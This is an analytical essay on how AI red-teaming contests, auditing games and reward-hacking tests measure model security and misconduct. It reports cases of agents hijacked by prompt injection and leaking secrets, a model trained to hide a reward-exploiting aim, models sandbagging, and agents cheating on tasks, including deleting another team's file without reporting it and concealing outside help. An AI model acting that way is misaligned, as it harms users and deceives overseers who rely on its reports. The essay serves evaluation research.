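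Successes against each model reportedly accumulated at a roughly constant rate, which Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, takes as a sign that more effort always produces more breaks. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an old attack with one word changed counted as a new success. The constant rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that participants kept finding new weaknesses.

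Nasr and colleagues' contest gives the clearest sign that participants can distort an attack success rate. They ran the same task with and without each of five defences on six versions of different models. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, attacks succeeded more often against the defended model. For example, the success rate against one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.8% without a filter called Protect AI Detector and 32.5% with it.

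A filter that blocks suspicious text is unlikely to make an agent easier to hijack, even though most of these defences look harmful if judged by the raw rates. It is more likely that entrants brought attacks they had already perfected on the undefended version, or that the weaker entrants skipped the defended one.

**Transfer between models** gives better evidence about the models, because it tests them with the same attacks. After the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues retried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, leaving out the computer-screen scenarios for those that couldn't process images. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Uneven effort during the competition can't explain a gap that large between Opus and the rest.

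The order among the weaker models is less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest rate in the competition but not in the reruns. The choice of attacks also affected the rerun results, since 344 attacks came from successes against Gemini and only 44 from successes against Opus, and each model's reruns included the attacks that had already succeeded against it.

Those 44 attacks on Opus worked on other models 44–81% of the time, while none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the strongest models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. Another possible reason is that Opus failed in only 13 scenarios, which may have been the easiest to attack on every model. Comparing transfer rates within the same scenarios would show how much of the difference this explains.

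**Agreement between competitions** is encouraging but limited. Claude models had the lowest rates in both of Gray Swan's competitions, but no model that Gray Swan has named appeared in both, so the agreement is about developers, not particular models. Some people may also have entered both competitions. Gray Swan runs a weekly practice contest, *Proving Ground*, which offers prize money and a record to show employers. Regular entrants could have become much better between 2025 and 2026, so the similar overall rates of 3.5% and 3.2% aren't evidence that the models' resistance to attack stayed the same.

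Nasr and colleagues' contest used some of the same models as the 2026 competition, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to break than GPT-5 in both. But Grok 4 was the easiest of six models to break in one undefended challenge, with an attack success rate of 14.3%. In another, its rate was only 1.5%, compared with 9.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A different selection of scenarios could therefore have changed Grok 4's place in a ranking.

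Gray Swan gave the UK and US institutes the full results of the 2026 competition, which would settle most of this. With a record of every attempt by person, model and scenario, the institutes could estimate each entrant's skill separately from each model's resistance, as analysts can when every team in an attack-defence contest attacks every other. They could also remove the 50 most active entrants one at a time to see whether the ranking changed.

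The published 95% interval for agents that use software tools, 4.68% to 4.96%, is too narrow because one person may have made thousands of the attempts, so they are not independent. Resampling whole people instead of single attempts would give more accurate margins of error.

A future competition could better separate the models' defences from the attackers' skill by giving every entrant the same number of attempts on each model, in random order. Organisers could then have a second crowd attack the same unchanged models. If both crowds produced the same ranking, it would be much safer to treat that ranking as a property of the models.

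### What organisers gain, and what a ranking can't tell a buyer

Organisers have a strong case for running these competitions even if the rankings are imperfect. Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that tests with fixed attacks give a false sense of security. Nasr and colleagues' results support him. A standard fixed attack failed in every scenario they used to compare people with automation, while people broke every scenario. Anthropic's classifiers had blocked more than 95% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks before the public found a universal jailbreak.

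The attacks are also useful after a competition, for testing and training models. Gray Swan kept 4,700 attacks from the 2025 competition as a benchmark. A single attempt broke the tested models in 20–60% of scenarios, and ten attempts broke most of the models in nearly every scenario. The attacks also worked on two models that weren't in the competition. For the 2026 competition, Gray Swan gave developers the attacks on their own models to train against. It holds some attacks back for future tests and plans new rounds every quarter.

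It is less clear how far the results should guide someone choosing a model. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US institute CAISI, says that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of different models. Dziemian and colleagues caution against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use. Both positions are reasonable. The difference between 0.5% and 8.5% is large enough to influence a purchase, especially as the reruns also favoured Opus. The difference between Sonnet's 1.0% and Haiku's 1.3% is too small to guide a choice, since only Haiku had thinking switched on.

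A low rate can also make a model sound safer than it is. The table gives five figures for Claude Opus 4.5, all from Gray Swan's tests. The last two come from The Decoder's article *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| What was counted | Result for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Competition attempts that met all the criteria, usually including concealment | 0.5% |
| Competition attempts that caused the harmful action | About 2% |
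| Reruns of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| One attempt with a very strong attack, in a separate benchmark | 4.7% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts, in the same benchmark | 63% |

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attack, because entrants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers rarely have that much information. But the rates average over beginners and failed experiments, so they aren't an upper bound on what an expert can do. Gray Swan's rules also forbid automated tools that a real attacker could use.

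Real products may also do better than the competition suggests, because the organisers asked developers to switch off the extra filters that many companies put around their models. Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 failed. Opus 4.6 may be more resistant than Opus 4.5, but the challenge tested only one task, and Opus 4.5 had also withstood every attack in 24 of Gray Swan's 37 scenarios. A company that plans to let an agent read its email would learn more from hiring a few of the top entrants to attack its own set-up, with its filters switched on, than from these results.

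## Contests and tests that score defenders, auditors or unprompted misconduct

In a competition to break AI models, the entrants supply the harmful intent. Their success rate measures how well a model resists hostile users and planted instructions, but not whether the model, without being attacked, pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

A model can have either problem without the other. A model that obeys everyone is easy to misuse but may do nothing harmful when its user is honest. Another might refuse every hostile request but, when an honest user asks it to fix a program, rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes.

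Contests to break safeguards therefore give little direct evidence about unintended aims. A successful attack shows what an attacker can make the model do, which may differ from what it does unprompted. A failed attack doesn't rule out a hidden aim, because a model that has one may still refuse an attacker's requests. Entrants also earn points only for violations on the organisers' list, so they have no reason to report an agent that cuts corners unprompted.

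### How the SaTML contest scored defences

Some contests reward people for building safeguards as well as for breaking them. At the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), teams tried to stop a language model from revealing a six-character secret. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes separate defence and attack phases. A defence consisted of a short prompt and up to two filters for the model's replies, one written as a program and one run by a language model. Once the defences were final, teams attacked each other's, first in unlimited practice and then in scored chats. The protected models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now long out of date.

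Each defence started with a value of 1 and lost 15% of its remaining value whenever another team extracted its secret. It was therefore worth 0.85^*n* after *n* teams had succeeded, or 0.44 after five. The defence with the highest value won.

The organisers tested each defence on ordinary exam-style questions and inspected it by hand to exclude any that refused every request. They accepted 44 of the 72 submissions. The threshold was lenient, and a defence that passed gained nothing by being more useful.

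None of the 44 defences held against every team. Attackers extracted a secret in only 4% of the 137,063 chats, but they could keep trying. Including practice chats, there were 1,186 pairings of a team with a defence it attacked, and the team extracted a secret in 610 of them (51%).

The score counted how many teams broke a defence, not how many tried. A defence broken by five of ten teams would have a value of 0.44, while one broken by six of 30 would have a value of 0.38, despite resisting a much larger share of its attackers. This could have affected the ranking, because teams tried only about 41% of the possible pairings of attacker and defence. The organisers partly offset the problem by making attackers' points proportional to a defence's remaining value, which gave teams a reason to attack the defences that the fewest teams had broken.

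Two of the three prize-winning defence teams, Hestia and WreckTheLine, also won prizes for attacking. Attack and defence skill seem to have been correlated here, although experience or free time could explain both. All three winning defences used decoys, which are fake secrets for the model to reveal instead of the real one. It's less clear how a company would use decoys to protect thousands of customer records.

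The more capable model wasn't easier to defend. Members of the team Hestia noted that six of the seven best defences used Llama 2, even though GPT-3.5 followed instructions better. Once an attacker got GPT-3.5 to comply, it could also follow complicated instructions for encoding the secret in a form that the filters missed.

### Amazon's tournaments between attackers and defenders

The Amazon Nova AI Challenge of 2025 had a more balanced design, in which five university teams built automated attackers and five others made a small Amazon coding model safer. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that every attacker faced every defender in each of three tournaments, with 200 scored conversations per pairing. An attack succeeded if the defender wrote Python code with a security flaw or helped with a malicious request. Software checked the code for flaws, and three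 security experts voted on the remaining conversations.

The organisers multiplied each attacker's success rate by a measure of how varied its successful attacks were, so that repeating one trick earned less. They gave each defender a score of

average defence success rate × (*U*/100)⁴,

where *U* is the model's usefulness as a percentage of the original model's, capped at 100. The fourth power makes this a severe penalty, and a defender that lost 16% of its usefulness lost half its score. In the first tournament, one defender resisted 87.1% of attacks but kept only 74.7% of its usefulness. It scored 27.1 and came fourth, behind a defender that had resisted only 50.3% of attacks and lost no usefulness.

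The choice of exponent also determined who won the second tournament. The most resistant defender scored 78.1 points, with a success rate of 86.6% and a usefulness of 97.45%. The winner scored 79.2 points, with a success rate of 79.2% and a usefulness of 100%. If usefulness had been raised to the third power instead of the fourth, the most resistant defender would have won with 80.1 points. Neither exponent is obviously correct, because the right trade-off depends on who will use the model.

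The full set of pairings shows how much the rankings depended on the attackers. The table gives the attack success rates in the third tournament, with attackers and defenders numbered by final rank.

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 | Attacker 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 44.5% | 15.5% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| Defender 2 | 65.5% | 18.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% |
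| Defender 3 | 38.5% | 17.5% | 36.0% | 22.5% | 10.5% | 25.0% |
| Defender 4 | 61.5% | 19.0% | 16.0% | 23.5% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Defender 5 | 83.5% | 60.5% | 35.5% | 35.0% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

Defender 2 was the best of the five against three of the attackers but fourth against the strongest. Without Attacker 1, Defender 2 would have won the tournament. A single defence rating per team can't describe these results, since a higher-rated defender should do better against every attacker. Defender 5 was last or nearly last against all of them, so its low rank is much more trustworthy.

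Reliability also affected the scores. The published counts imply that the organisers treated a defender's failed conversations as successful attacks, although a coding assistant that doesn't respond inconveniences its user without giving an attacker anything. Defender 3 had 119 failed conversations out of 1,000. If the organisers had excluded them, it would have scored 82.2 and practically tied with Defender 1.

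Much of the contest measured how securely the models wrote code. In the third tournament, flawed code accounted for 85% of the successful attacks. An honest user could receive the same flawed code, which would usually reflect a lack of skill and is little evidence of whether the model has aims of its own. Some defenders also trained with the scoring software. Carnegie Mellon's team used it as part of the reward for one of its models, so the team's results may overstate how secure the code was by other standards.

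Sahai and colleagues report large changes in rank between tournaments, which they attribute to defenders training on earlier attacks. Successful attacks gave every defender examples to learn from, and weaker defenders collected more examples of their own failures. A team could therefore benefit from holding back its best technique until the final. Sahai and colleagues suggest holding tournaments more often and taking a weighted average of the results.

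In the final, eight expert judges attacked the defenders, tested their usefulness and then chose the winners. The University of California, Santa Barbara names PurpCorn-PLAN, from the University of Illinois, as the winning defence team. The tournament results are anonymous, so outsiders can't compare the judges' choice with the earlier rankings.

The organisers had struggled to write new usefulness tests as quickly as attackers changed their methods. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* for the 2026 challenge also requires the attacking teams to build simulated honest users. The teams earn points for the usefulness of the applications those users create with the defenders' models. This gives the people who know the latest attacks a reason to check that defenders haven't become overcautious.

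### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains an unwanted aim into a model, and auditors who don't know the aim try to identify it. The auditors earn the credit, and the organisers know the right answer.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score responses during training, even where the scoring was flawed. They first trained it on invented documents describing supposed flaws, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited other flaws that it had encountered only in the documents.

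Four teams had three days to investigate. Three had access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the aim. They analysed the model's internal activity, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and searched the training data for clues. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the aim.

The game shows that skilled auditors with deep access can find a concealed aim. Three of the four teams succeeded, but with so few teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The evidence that access made the difference is also weak, because if one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access.

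All four teams examined a model that had a hidden aim, so the game can't show how often auditors would report one in a model that had none. Without that rate, nobody can tell how strong the evidence is when an auditor reports a hidden aim.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later game that addressed this by mixing normal models with others trained to deliberately underperform on tests. The auditors couldn't reliably tell them apart. Further training on a correct example restored the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes also improved normal models, so using it to detect underperformance was prone to false alarms.

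A planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Planting an aim requires training material, and auditors who can search that material may find the aim there. Auditors in a game also expect to find something, and somebody has already put the aim into words. An accidental aim might be vague or appear only in rare situations, and it might come from millions of small influences in training.

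On the other hand, Marks and colleagues trained their model to hide its aim, and a model with an accidental aim may not hide it. An accidental aim might also affect so much of the model's behaviour that ordinary users notice it. Success in an auditing game is therefore good evidence that auditors can find similar planted aims, but it doesn't give a detection rate for accidental ones.

### Testing for misconduct without an attacker

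Developers can also give a model ordinary work and record whether it cheats. This takes far fewer resources than an audit and requires no attacker. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task without doing the intended work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using and reported nothing.

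The cheating rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 was 1.2% to 7.8%, so differences of a few points between the models that cheated least are uncertain. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance. Like average attack success rates, these figures don't show whether a model cheats constantly in a few scenarios or occasionally in many.

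The tracker's other tests support treating resistance to attack as separate from cheating. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection, although they cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. A model can also do better on both, however. Astra cheated less than Gemini 4 Neon and was better at resisting jailbreaks about chemical weapons.

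Without human attackers, every model faces the same situations, and neither prizes nor a few unusually skilled people can change the result. Testers can also run the same scenarios on next year's models. But nobody is searching for the situations in which a particular model behaves worst, so the results cover only what the designers thought of. Several studies suggest that this matters:

- **Difficulty.** *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A model may be honest mainly when honest work is enough to succeed.
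- **Opportunity.** The same benchmark's developers cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, with simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit. The implied fall from about 6.5% to 0.8% happened without any change to the models.
- **Company.** Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A test of single agents would miss this.

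Measuring cheating also requires a definition of it. The AI Security Institute counts actions that are outside a test's permitted scope or explicitly prohibited by its rules. It used an AI monitor to search records of its security tests and regards the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. NIST similarly warns that its counts show what its detection tool found and aren't absolute claims about any model. Asking the models is no substitute for monitoring. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in the institute's study cheated and, when asked afterwards, said it was wrong less than half the time.

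*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses software instead of a judge to detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the planted shortcuts, so an agent that invents a different one may go unnoticed.

A high cheating rate doesn't establish that a model has an unintended aim, either. An agent may have misunderstood its instructions or failed to notice that a file belonged to someone else. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra played chess in a test of its own ability. Astra used a chess program in all 20 runs, but in none of five after Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help. Ambiguous wording seems to explain much of the original result, but it less easily explains why the model never disclosed the program's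 help in its final answers.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if something about a scenario reveals that it is a test. Suppose a model cheats in a share *c* of the runs it takes for real work and never cheats when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *q* of the runs, testers will measure a rate of

(1 − *q*) × *c*.

A model with *c* = 20% and *q* = 95% would have a measured rate of 1%. A model with *c* = 4% that never recognised a test would have a measured rate of 4%, so it would look worse even though it would cheat far less in real use. Running the test more times wouldn't correct this error.

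Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Hoang told Astra that it was being evaluated, and it still used the chess program every time until the definition changed. A model might cheat more in an obvious test if it treats the test as a puzzle in which any solution is acceptable. The direction of the bias can therefore differ between models and scenarios.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters less in a contest that aims to find failures. If an attacker gets dangerous instructions from the model, the model can produce them, whether or not it recognised the contest. But a developer that cites a low cheating rate as evidence of good conduct needs to know that the model would have behaved the same way outside the test.

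Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though a model may detect a test without any sign of it in that reasoning. They can also compare cheating rates on matched versions of a scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one built from records of real work. The most direct check is to apply the same monitor to real use, with users' permission. If a model cheats in 1% of test runs and 10% of similar real tasks, the test underestimates the cheating rate tenfold, whatever the reason.
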